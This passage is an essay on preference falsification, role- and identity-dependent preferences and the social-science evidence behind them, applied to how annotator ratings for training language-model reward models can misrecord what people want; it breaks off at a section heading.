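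The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Of the men who had seen the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men and 6% of the others said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home. For 9.4% of the informed men and 7.4% of the others, the wife was working outside the home, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These later results rely on the husbands' own reports, and about a quarter of the original participants are missing.

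The men might have agreed with the statement only because they thought the researchers wanted them to. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues included a list experiment in a national online survey of about 1,500 men. The list experiment estimated support at 80%, compared with 82% when the men were asked directly. A list experiment of that size could miss a difference of several points, but it would not show 80% support if most men were opposed.

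Bursztyn and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. Preference falsification can produce it, but so can a lack of discussion. Many men in a further survey said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men misjudged others' views far more than men who discussed it often. The term "pluralistic ignorance" fits only loosely, since the average man at the hotel guessed that most of the others agreed with him. But when the researchers phoned months later, the uninformed men estimated support among their neighbours at only 44%.

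*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation but found markedly different patterns in answers about how women's work affects the family. A man may think that women should be allowed to work and still worry about his own children if his wife does. A learner that inferred men's views from whether their wives worked would have recorded widespread opposition. Asking annotators what most people around them find acceptable would not have helped, because the learner would then have recorded their misjudgements of one another.

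### Do partisans mean what they tell pollsters?

The US budget deficit fell under Bill Clinton, and inflation fell under Ronald Reagan. In surveys, however, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Reagan. Political scientists disagree about whether supporters of the two parties really believe different things or are partly giving answers that show support for their own side.

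Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, offered people small payments both for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know. The gap between the parties' answers shrank sharply, and the researchers concluded that it "may be more illusory than real". Paying for "don't know" matters because people who don't know an answer may guess in their party's favour, which isn't lying but doesn't express much of a belief either. Bullock and colleagues found that Americans know little about politics but often recognise that they don't know.

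Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna asked about economic conditions in two nationally representative surveys. They paid some respondents for accuracy and told others that accurate answers were important to the researchers. According to Prior's summary in Washington Monthly, each method cut partisan differences by about half. The appeal's success is striking because respondents lost no money by ignoring it.

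But a smaller gap when people are paid for correct answers does not prove that their original answers were insincere. Payment may make people think harder, or give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct. A voter who believes the government fakes its unemployment figures can still repeat the official figure to earn a dollar, in which case the payment has made his answer less sincere.

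Some later studies suggest that the disagreement is sincere. In 2021, Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar found that much of the partisan gap remained when they paid respondents for correct answers. In 2023, James Fahey tried to get more accurate answers from Republicans and independents about false claims on the 2020 election and public health, but his treatments did not reduce the share who endorsed the claims. Defenders of the first reading can reply that a small incentive may be too weak to outweigh the satisfaction of supporting one's side.

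Both sets of results may be right about different questions. Someone who has noticed prices rising but says they are steady can easily give the accurate answer when offered a dollar. People who claim an election was stolen may care more about that claim, and they may have heard it from sources they trust. Many people also have no settled belief to report or conceal. According to *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, political scientists widely accept that people form many of their survey answers on the spot.

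### Slogans as statements of value

Some developers guide AI systems with values written in ordinary language, such as the principles in a chatbot's constitution. Edelman and colleagues warn that this approach can leave systems "captured by political slogans", because it does not separate values from the other things people put into words. Asking the public for such principles raises a problem that resembles the one in partisan surveys but is harder to solve. Survey researchers can pay respondents for correctly saying whether the deficit rose or fell, but developers can't do the same for values, because there is no official record of what someone values.

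Suppose a man proposes the principle "Free speech comes first". He may want everybody to be able to speak without fear, or he may be showing support for a political camp that often uses the phrase. He may also mean both, having joined the camp because he cares about free speech. To find out, a developer could ask him whether the chatbot should help a user write a leaflet attacking his own party. He will say yes if he cares only about free speech and no if he cares only about the camp. If he cares about both, he may hesitate.

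If 60 of 100 people endorse the slogan but 25 of them want it to protect only their own side, a chatbot that applies it to everyone will do something that only 35 of the 100 intended. Interviews designed to find out what people mean by a slogan therefore ask about particular cases and reasons, although people can answer those questions with slogans too. A person may also deeply value loyalty, so a developer can't just discard it as noise. But a chatbot that serves millions of people could respect the man's loyalty by helping him campaign for his party, without favouring that party when it talks to everyone else.

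### Why more annotators do not help

Adding annotators does not average out a pressure they all share. Suppose 60% of annotators privately prefer a frank answer about immigration to an evasive one, but their managers can see their choices. If this pressure lowers the frank answer's score by 1 relative to the evasive one, only about 36% will choose it. With 20 annotators, the margin of error is about 21 points, so the developer can't be sure which answer most annotators would choose. With 2,000, the margin is about 2 points, and the developer can wrongly conclude with confidence that most annotators prefer the evasive answer.

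Checking annotators against one another can make this worse. An annotator who chooses the frank answer because she prefers it will agree with only about a third of her colleagues, while one who gives in to the pressure will agree with nearly two thirds. If the developer drops the annotators who disagree most often, it will drop the honest ones first.

Having people judge the same answers under different pressures would help more. If similar annotators whose managers can't see their clicks choose the frank answer 60% of the time, the developer can compare that rate with the watched annotators' rate to estimate the effect of being watched. This comparison can't reveal pressures that both groups share, such as a fear of seeming prejudiced that people feel even when alone. Researchers have found several shared errors in the ratings used to train language models.

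### Which answer should count

In Kuran's model, a private preference is the position a person would take in a secret ballot. That makes it more candid than a public statement, but not necessarily wiser or fairer. A manager may privately prefer not to hire people over 50 but tell his colleagues that age should make no difference. If he thinks his private preference is indefensible, his public answer better reflects the standard he believes he should meet. A hiring system trained on his anonymous choices would learn his prejudice rather than that standard.

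Which answer to use also depends on the purpose. The blog post *The Myth of the Rational Voter* objects that real elections resemble the unpaid condition in the experiment by Bullock and colleagues, because a single vote is so unlikely to decide the result. A voter loses almost nothing by acting on a claim that she would drop for a dollar. Her unpaid answer may therefore be the better guide to how she will vote, even if her paid answer better reflects what she knows.

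The private answers from the Riyadh hotel came from husbands, so they can't show what the wives wanted. Bursztyn and colleagues also worked with a survey company recruiting about 300 women who had shown interest in making calls from home. The company let them choose between that job and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Only 18% chose the malls, but the share was 15 percentage points higher among women who had learned that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. The women's choices, too, depended partly on what they thought men would accept.

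In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran argued that preference falsification can eventually change private preferences, because people form opinions partly from what others say in public. If teachers who dislike the uniform never explain why, new colleagues will hear only arguments in its favour and may come to support it sincerely. Even a perfectly anonymous survey would then find no gap between what the new teachers say and what they want, although they might have disliked the uniform if their older colleagues had spoken freely.

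## Preferences that depend on role and group identity

The teachers who praised a school uniform they disliked had one sincere preference and hid it. A person can also hold two sincere preferences that conflict. Ruth is a judge, and her friend Sam has refused to pay a builder the £2,000 he owes under a valid contract. As Sam's friend, Ruth would rather he kept the money because he has just lost his job, but as a judge she would rather make him pay. These are role-dependent preferences, rankings that a person holds in a particular role, such as judge, parent or employee.

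People who find an inconsistency in their rankings usually want to correct it, but Ruth sees no mistake in either of hers, which is a reason not to call her inconsistent. A judge who had only the friend's ranking would be a bad judge. One could say that she has two preferences, one for each role. Or she may have a single preference over options more specific than "Sam keeps the money", since she would be glad if the builder gave up his claim and appalled if a judge ignored the contract.

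The last two readings are both consistent with Ruth's rulings and her remarks over dinner. The difference between them matters only when she has to choose between her roles, for example when Sam's case reaches her court and she must decide whether to hear it. A single preference would already cover that choice, but if she has two, something else has to determine which one counts, and courts have rules on conflicts of interest for this purpose.

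The judge's ranking may also be more a judgement about what the law requires than a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that alignment methods often confuse people's judgements under a particular norm with their all-things-considered preferences.

### The last apple and the best chair

The economist Amartya Sen collected cases in which sensible people seem to violate the usual tests of consistency. In one, a polite guest takes an apple from a basket of two but takes nothing if only one is left. One common test requires that an option chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. The guest fails this test because he turns down an apple he would have taken if there were another in the basket, yet he is following a simple rule of never taking the last one.

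In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would leave if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is the same, but the guest has learned something about the host from the longer menu. Sen calls such preferences menu-dependent.

A preference can also depend on who makes the choice. At a garden party, a guest would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she won't hurry over to claim it herself. She would end up in the same chair either way, so a ranking of chairs can't explain her reluctance.

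Preference learning usually assumes that how a person ranks two answers doesn't depend on which other answers they were shown. InstructGPT's developers, for example, assumed this when they broke a contractor's ranking of nine answers into pairs.

### Describing the options more finely

Defenders of consistency reply that Sen has described the options badly. They say taking the last apple is a different option from taking an apple and leaving another behind, so a guest who declines the first but accepts the second has not reversed a preference. Redescribing the options also works for the chair, which the guest either receives or grabs, and for Ruth's two rankings.

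Redescribing the options can make any set of choices look consistent. If a man prefers tea to coffee on odd dates and coffee to tea on even ones, we can treat tea on an odd date and tea on an even date as different options. Under a theory that allows any redescription, no one's choices are ever inconsistent, and the theory can't predict new choices because any new setting may count as a new option. The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if the difference could make it rational to prefer one to the other. A difference in politeness passes this test, unlike a difference in date. But applying the test requires a view about what is worth caring about, which can't be inferred from choices alone. Sen argued similarly in 1993 that choices can be called inconsistent only by reference to what the person is trying to do.

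Redescription also multiplies the options. If ten answers count as different options in each of six roles, there are 60 options, with 270 pairs within roles and 1,500 across them. Many of the pairs across roles are choices that nobody can face. For example, a guest can't choose between the last apple in a basket and the same apple with another beside it. A complete ranking must still include such pairs, even though no choice between them could serve as evidence.

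### Commitment and identity

Sen's 1977 essay "Rational Fools" concerns the gap between what people choose and what is good for them. He distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If you act to stop someone's torture because hearing about it makes you feel ill, you act from sympathy, and stopping it makes you better off. If hearing about it makes you feel no worse but you act because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose an option they expect to be worse for them than another available one.

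Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first politely invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the smaller one, and the second points out that this is the apple he got. The reply would be fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple because he enjoyed the other's pleasure. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of a commitment to good manners, and that he expected the same from his friend.

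Ruth would be acting from commitment if she ordered Sam to pay. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks economists can handle such cases by defining a preference as a ranking that already includes everything the person considers relevant, including duties. Under this definition, Ruth prefers to order Sam to pay, so her choice matches her preference, but her preference no longer shows what would benefit her. Sen suggested giving people several rankings, for example one for their interests and one for their moral views, along with a ranking of those rankings.

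Elizabeth Anderson, in a 2001 commentary on Sen, argued that a person has to know who she is before she can know which ranking to act on. Suppose two flatmates each prefer a clean flat to a dirty one, but each would rather leave the cleaning to the other. Each does better individually by not cleaning, whatever the other does, but as a household they do better if both clean. Telling them to do what is best doesn't resolve this, because it leaves open whether "I" or "we" are deciding. Anderson concludes that identity comes before principles of rational choice. Her argument is close to team reasoning, but she draws the wider lesson that commitment is rational for people who see themselves as members of a group and act on reasons the group can share.

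It is less clear how people should decide who they are. If Ruth adopts whichever identity she prefers, her preference comes before her identity after all. But often she doesn't choose her identity. The state appointed her as a judge, her friendship with Sam grew over twenty years, and the court's rules determine which of these matters in court. Anderson's argument is stronger for roles like these than for the flatmates, who could reasonably think of themselves either way.

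### Three models

Social scientists have modelled more precisely how a role or identity affects a choice. Suppose Omar buys supplies for a hospital, and a supplier has just offered him a £200 watch. Three of the best-known models lead to different advice about his case.

George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton added identity to the utility function in 2000. In their model, people belong to social categories, each with prescriptions for how its members should behave. Someone who breaks a prescription loses utility, and so may other members of the category, who can respond. Suppose that taking a £200 watch would cost Omar the equivalent of £150 in self-respect, leaving him £50 better off. His colleague Priya would feel that he had shamed their profession, a loss to her of £80. She could make good that loss by shunning him, which would cost her £50 and him £100. Omar foresees that she would do so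 and refuses the watch. He would accept a £300 watch and put up with the shunning.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri looks instead at what Omar expects of his colleagues. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), a rule is a social norm if enough people know of it and prefer to follow it as long as they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should. Those others may also punish people who break it. Omar's preference for refusing gifts is therefore conditional. If he finds out that most buyers in the hospital wear watches from suppliers, he may accept his, even if they all say that nobody should.

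Bicchieri also gives a formula for how much a norm weighs in a person's choice once the conditions hold. It takes the person's own gain and subtracts k times the largest loss that their breach causes anyone, where k is their sensitivity to the norm. If Omar divides £10 with a stranger and the norm is an equal split, keeping £8 gains him an extra £3, but the formula subtracts 3k, so he splits equally only if k is above 1. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao found in experiments that when people learned that most others had shared selfishly but thought one ought to share fairly, their own sharing followed what the others did.

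James March and Johan Olsen, who studied political institutions, doubted that people in roles weigh gains and losses at all. They contrasted a logic of consequences, in which people ask what an action will bring them, with a logic of appropriateness, in which they ask what someone like them does in a situation like this. Leibo and colleagues took the central question of their theory from March and Olsen, and cite them for the observation that an action can be fitting for a judge but not for a litigant. On this account, Omar, a hospital buyer, declines a watch from a supplier because he recognises it as the sort of gift a buyer declines. A more expensive watch would only look more like a bribe. He might accept the same watch as a wedding present if the supplier were also his cousin.

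The wedding shows a gap in the third model. Omar is both a buyer and a cousin, so he can't work out what someone like him does until he knows which role he is in. Akerlof and Kranton's model has a similar gap, since anyone using it must first know which category's prescriptions apply and how much they weigh. Experimenters have tried to fill it by drawing people's attention to one identity and watching whether their choices change.

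### Ethnic identity and patience

Benjamin, Choi and Strickland (2010), in *Social Identity and Preferences*, used this method to study patience with money. To interpret the results, Benjamin and colleagues simplified Akerlof and Kranton's model. A person's choice x is a weighted average of two numbers:

x = (1 − w)·x₀ + w·x_C

Here x₀ is what a person would choose without considering her identity, x_C is what her group's norm prescribes, and w is the weight of the group in her decision. Suppose a woman would, left to herself, spend $60 of every $100 now, while her group's norm is to spend $20. If w is 0.25, she spends $50. If a prime (a cue that brings the group to mind) raises w to 0.5, she spends $40. The experimenter observes neither x₀ nor x_C, but can tell from the direction of the change whether the norm is above or below her own taste.

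The first experiment involved 71 Harvard undergraduates of Asian descent and 66 of white descent. A random half first answered questions about the languages their families spoke and how many generations had lived in the United States. The others answered questions about meal plans and cable television. Everyone then made 46 choices between a few dollars sooner and a larger sum a week later, and was paid for one choice selected at random from the whole session.

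Among the Asian-American students, the questions about family reduced the share of impatient choices by 14 percentage points. For one set of choices, the median interest rate they required to wait a week fell from 8.8% to 2.1%. The white students' choices didn't change significantly, and neither group became more or less willing to gamble. Without the questions about family, the Asian-American students were slightly more impatient than the white students, so simply comparing the two groups would have wrongly suggested that the Asian-American norm favored impatience.

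In a second experiment, with 511 students at Temple University and the University of Michigan, black students whose families had long lived in the United States became more patient when the questions concerned race, while black immigrants did not. White students also became more patient this time. Reminding students of their gender had no effect. The abstract of a 2007 draft by Benjamin and colleagues reported the same result for Asian-American students but different results for race and gender. In that draft, a reminder of race made non-immigrant black students more cautious, and a reminder of gender moved students towards the gender norms they thought more common. Because the race and gender results changed so much between versions, they deserve less confidence than the result for Asian-American students.

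### Reminding bankers of their jobs

The most famous experiment of this kind, reported in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014), tested the honesty of 128 employees of a large international bank. Sixty-one of them, chosen at random, answered seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them. The other 67 answered unrelated questions, such as how much television they watched. Each then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, knowing in advance which side would win about $20 on each toss. They would receive their reported winnings only if these were at least as high as those of a randomly drawn participant in a pilot study.

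Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but honest reports should average 50% wins. The employees who had answered questions about television reported 51.6%, and those who had answered questions about work reported 58.2%. The second group's 8.2-point excess over 50% implies that they reported about 16% of their losing tosses as wins.

Cohn and colleagues found no significant effect of similar questions on 133 employees in other industries, or of questions about banking on 222 students. They also tested whether thinking about work leads bankers to expect more cheating from other bankers, an explanation in the spirit of Bicchieri's model. When 142 people in banking predicted their colleagues' reports, the questions about work did not change their predictions. But bankers reminded of their work agreed more strongly that social status depends mainly on financial success. The University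 of Zurich (2014), where the researchers worked, stressed that the study did not show that bankers are dishonest in general.

Five years later, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the task with 768 employees of two commercial banks:

| | Wins reported without the reminder | Wins reported after questions about work |
|---|---|---|
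| Original bank (128) | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Asia-Pacific bank (620) | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Middle Eastern bank (148) | 54.9% | 56.9% |

Neither of the new differences was statistically significant. Combined, the two new banks show an increase of about 1 point, with a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, so an effect as large as the original 6.6 points is very unlikely in those banks. The original estimate was imprecise, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so a true effect of 2 or 3 points would be compatible with both studies.

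The new banks may also have been unusual. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) reports that the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only the two commercial banks agreed to take part. *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (Ritter, 2019) describes the reply from Cohn and colleagues, who said that banks with a history of misconduct were probably the least willing to take part, and that the bank in their own study had been involved in several prominent legal disputes. This reasonably defends the original result, but it also narrows the claim from banking culture to the culture of one bank, or of banks like it.

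In the data that Rahwan and colleagues assembled, employees from other industries in the 2014 study reported 57.8% wins on average, almost the same as the bankers who had been thinking about work. The bankers who had answered questions about television were the unusual group, reporting fewer wins. The reminder of work may have activated a dishonest norm, or it may have made exceptionally honest bankers behave like everyone else. The television group had 67 people, so its lower number of reported wins could also be partly chance.

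### How far to trust a reminder

Other experiments with identity primes have had equally mixed results. Benjamin and colleagues borrowed their questions about family from a 1999 study by Margaret Shih, Todd Pittinsky and Nalini Ambady, in which Asian-American women did better on a mathematics test when reminded of their ethnicity and worse when reminded of their gender. Two teams repeated that study in 2014. One found the pattern only after excluding women who didn't know the stereotypes, and the other did not find it. In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Maréchal mentions a study in which prison inmates cheated more at a coin-tossing game when reminded of their criminal past.

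*Self-categorization theory*, the theory behind these experiments, holds that a cue moves people towards the norms of a group they belong to. *Are Parents Patient?*, an experiment on the parental role, found that thinking about parenthood had no overall effect on patience with money and made only people without children more impatient. The theory does not predict this result. If a cue can move people towards a role they don't occupy, some of its effect may come from the idea it suggests and have little to do with identity.

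The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that a few survey questions will reliably change what people choose. We can infer much less from it about the effects of roles themselves. Ruth doesn't need a questionnaire to remind her that she is a judge, because her robe and the courtroom already do. The comparison groups may also have been thinking about their jobs without the seven survey questions, since Rahwan and colleagues told all their participants that the study concerned norms and attitudes among professionals.

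### Following the party

Telling people what their group thinks has affected their preferences more than reminding them that they belong to the group. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported four studies in which students judged invented welfare policies. A generous version paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, plus full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. A harsh version paid $250, with few other benefits and a lifetime limit of 18 months. No American programme at the time was more generous than the first or harsher than the second.

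In one study, 54 liberal students read one of the policies and rated it from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Some also read which party supported it:

| | Generous policy | Harsh policy |
|---|---|---|
| No party mentioned | 4.75 | 3.31 |
| Generous policy backed by Republicans, harsh one by Democrats | 3.20 | 5.00 |

The party labels reversed the ranking. In another study, conservatives behaved the same way, rating policies 5.49 on average when Republicans supported them and 2.69 when Democrats did. The size of the benefits had no direct effect on either side. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as closely as other students did. Yet when the students rated what had influenced them, they put the details of the policy and their own philosophy of government far above the views of Democrats and Republicans.

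Cohen had 31 conservatives compare both policies side by side. Those who saw the parties' positions said they had read just as closely as the rest, and they remembered about as many details, so the labels did not seem to persuade people by making them stop reading. Cohen's explanation is that the group's judgement changes what people take the policy to be. A Republican who hears that Republicans support a job-training scheme thinks of it as teaching skills, but might otherwise have thought of it as giving money away. A final study found such shifts in the facts students assumed about a policy and the moral values they associated with it.

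If this is right, group identity partly determines how people describe a policy, much as philosophers redescribe the options in Sen's apple example. The students' ranking may still have been fixed, since they may always have preferred policies that help people without waste and only changed their minds about which policy that was. The party's support could also have been evidence. Someone who shares her party's aims and lacks the time to study welfare can reasonably assume that its legislators have noticed something she missed.

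Later research supports part of this reading. A London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2019) describes a study in which Democrats accepted either a sales tax or an income tax, depending on their party's position, until they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. Republicans likewise followed their party on preschool policy until they learned whose interests and values the policy served. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party labels, but thinking harder did not. The second finding is consistent with Cohen's study, in which conservatives read carefully and still followed their party.

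The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Each of Cohen's studies involved between 28 and 79 students, mostly chosen for their strong views, and the policies were unfamiliar. Cohen expected weaker effects on questions such as abortion, where people already know what the options mean to them. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* notes that estimates differ substantially between studies, and that a large effect would matter much less if it faded ten minutes after the survey.

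### The role behind a comparison

To take roles into account, a reward model needs data on the role in which an annotator made each comparison. The simplest approach would be to record each annotator's occupation and politics, but that would miss the fact that Ruth, who is a judge, ranks responses as a judge only some of the time.

Even a label for that role would leave her own taste uncertain. Suppose a group of nurses compare two answers to a parent's question about a child's fever. Answer A lists the warning signs in detail, and answer B is mainly reassuring. After questions about their hobbies, 65% of the nurses choose A, a difference in score of 0.6 under the Bradley–Terry formula. After questions about their work, 73% choose it, a difference of 1.0. In Benjamin and colleagues' model, each difference is a weighted average of what the nurses prefer personally and what their profession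 prescribes. Both of these accounts fit the data exactly:

| | Personal preference for A | Professional norm for A | Weight of the profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account | +0.2 | +2.2 | Rises from 20% to 40% |
| Second account | −1.0 | +1.4 | Rises from 67% to 83% |

The nurses slightly prefer A themselves under the first account but would much rather hear B under the second. More clicks of the same two kinds would not show which account is right. Developers could learn more by asking two questions, "Which answer should a nurse give?" and "Which would you want if this were your child?", and recording which question each click answers.

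Scoring each role separately creates another difficulty, because Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only relative to one another. If nurses compare answers only as nurses, and parents only as parents, we can't tell from the two sets of scores whether the best answer by a nurse's standards is better or worse than the best by a parent's. Somebody has to decide which set applies. In Ruth's case, the rules of the court determine this.

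That decision depends on who is asking as well as on who supplied the data. A nurse who asks about a fever may be working on a ward or caring for her own child, and she may word the question the same way in both cases.

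## What the ratings used to train language models record

A nurse paid to compare two answers about a child's fever may wonder whether the developer wants her professional opinion, her personal taste or its own policy. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely make this clear, even to themselves. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' wishes to cases the designers have no time to judge. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a population thinks. Or they can exercise authority by deciding, on a population's behalf, how the system should behave.

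The function determines what disagreement means. Suppose ten annotators answer a question and split seven to three:

| Function | What the split means | A question that Coyne thinks suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' wishes | Some annotators have misread the designers, possibly the seven | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about a fact | The seven are probably right | Is this dose of medicine correct? |
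| Evidence about a population's views | Roughly 70% of the population would agree with the seven | Is it offensive to repeat a rude word from a song? |
| Authority | The group has voted, and the three have lost | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? |

When the question is factual, how much a majority tells us depends on whether the annotators judged independently. If they did, each is right 70% of the time, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand, a seven-to-three majority is right about 97% of the time. But if the seven all learned the same myth about the medicine, their agreement is little more evidence than one person's opinion. Estimating a population's views requires a representative sample of more than ten people, since ten give a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

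Authority is harder to acquire. Coyne accepts that a lone contractor has no authority, but thinks a group could have some if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. Governments do something similar when they set up independent agencies.

InstructGPT's developers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. This makes sense if annotators are meant to apply the designers' preferences, but not if they are meant to represent the public. However, some of the instructions only asked annotators to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that an annotator could reasonably judge this by company policy, community standards or her own views. If annotators interpret the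 instructions differently, the reward model learns from answers to different questions.

Choosing a function also doesn't tell a developer why the annotators disagreed. A split of seven to three could arise in at least four ways:

- The annotators come from groups with different views.
- They belong to the same group but disagree as individuals.
- Each annotator's answer depends on the setting, and more of them happened to be in a setting that favoured one answer.
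- Some have no preference and clicked on something because the task required it.

### Asking the same person twice

The easiest way to find answers that express no preference is to ask the same question again. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many Americans gave nearly unrelated answers when researchers repeated the same political questions later. Such answers are called non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference can also change from one occasion to the next, but it has some basis in what the person cares about. Someone who values tact and dislikes evasiveness may score the same reply higher on a day when she notices its tact than on a day when she notices its evasiveness.

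In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of answer in two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests are. They used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the usual shift in a person's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). The paper's appendix gives a rate of about 55% for a much larger set of PRISM pairs, so the result depends heavily on which pairs count as similar.

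Some of these differences are reasonable. Both the prompt and the reply were identical in only 65 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of requests, and four of these pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating, such as the age of the children at risk. The other three differ only in wording, according to Ghafouri and colleagues. For these three, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of observations and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

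Other research also finds that annotators often contradict themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, cites a study by Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues in which people gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which a person had scored exactly the same reply from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They sorted the cases by hand:

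| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

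The researchers selected these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the 25 non-attitudes (57% of the cases) don't show what share of all ratings lack a preference behind them. The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgement. They generally called an inconsistency a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the reply, and they classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges this way. But PRISM participants saw up to four replies side by side at the start of a conversation. Someone might give a greeting 10 when the other replies were warmer and 100 when it was the best of the four. That would be a menu-dependent preference, like the polite guest's preference about the last apple.

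Random choices and constructed preferences affect a reward model differently. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer answer A strongly enough to choose it 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2 under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the remaining third choose at random, A gets 75% of all choices, and the estimated difference shrinks to 1.1. The model still ranks the answers correctly but underestimates how strongly the first group prefers A. Constructed preferences can reverse the ranking if the setting makes everyone think of the same consideration, for example if the instructions mention safety just before a close comparison between a cautious answer and a frank one.

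### Removing inconsistent annotators

A developer might respond by dropping the least consistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues found that this flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, so removing them made the verdicts stricter. In simulated panels of five, reported in an appendix, verdicts flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent annotators took part and for 11 when only the less consistent ones did. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

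This analysis measured inconsistency differently. For each annotator, the researchers divided how much her ratings varied across all the requests on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by how much they varied across random sets of requests. A high ratio could mean that she has no settled view of the theme, but it could also mean that she draws finer distinctions within it. An annotator who rates a question about the warning signs of self-harm near 0 and a request for methods near 100 would look less consistent than one who rates everything about self-harm at 90.

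The filter may therefore remove careful people along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model, but the flipped verdicts show that a filter meant to improve data quality can also change how strict a system is. Checking the annotators' demographic and psychological traits would not have revealed this, because those traits barely predicted who was inconsistent.

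The study measures instability but does not test its social causes. An annotator who always favours polite answers because her manager checks her work would pass every consistency test. So would someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" while her colleagues take it to mean "informative". A person whose scores change may have had a different audience in mind each time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that stable answers are more likely to reflect genuine preferences, but stability can't show whether a person would keep the same preference among different people.

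### Why people say they preferred a reply

Even a stable preference for one reply over another doesn't reveal what the person valued in it. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined the written feedback that PRISM's participants gave on conversations about values or controversial subjects. A language model sorted the reasons participants mentioned, allowing more than one per person. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the participant's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness, 29.5% factual accuracy and 17.4% fluency.

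If people chose mainly by values, they should mention values more often when the two replies express very different ones. Yao and colleagues divided the pairs into four groups by how far apart the replies' values were. The share of feedback that mentioned values rose from 5.7% in the closest group to 15.5% in the next, then fell to 13.9% and 10.4% in the furthest. However, people may not recognise or report their reasons. Cohen's students said that the details of a welfare policy had influenced them most, when they had followed their party. People may also call a reply helpful because it fits their values. The 11.4% is therefore better evidence of how people explain their choices than of what caused them.

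Yao and colleagues also created a dataset, Re³Culture, with more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants ranked the values relevant to a situation before writing a response to it. In one example, a participant from Singapore and another from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared most about accuracy, and the second about public safety and social order. Their shared answer would be a poor guide to what either of them would want a chatbot to do about a true report that might cause panic.

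Yao and colleagues used participants' answers to a standard values survey to predict which of two values they would rank higher in a particular situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants' rankings also changed with the topic. On average, they put conformity above self-direction in questions about law and social justice, but put self-direction well ahead in questions about their own lives.

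### Differences between groups and within them

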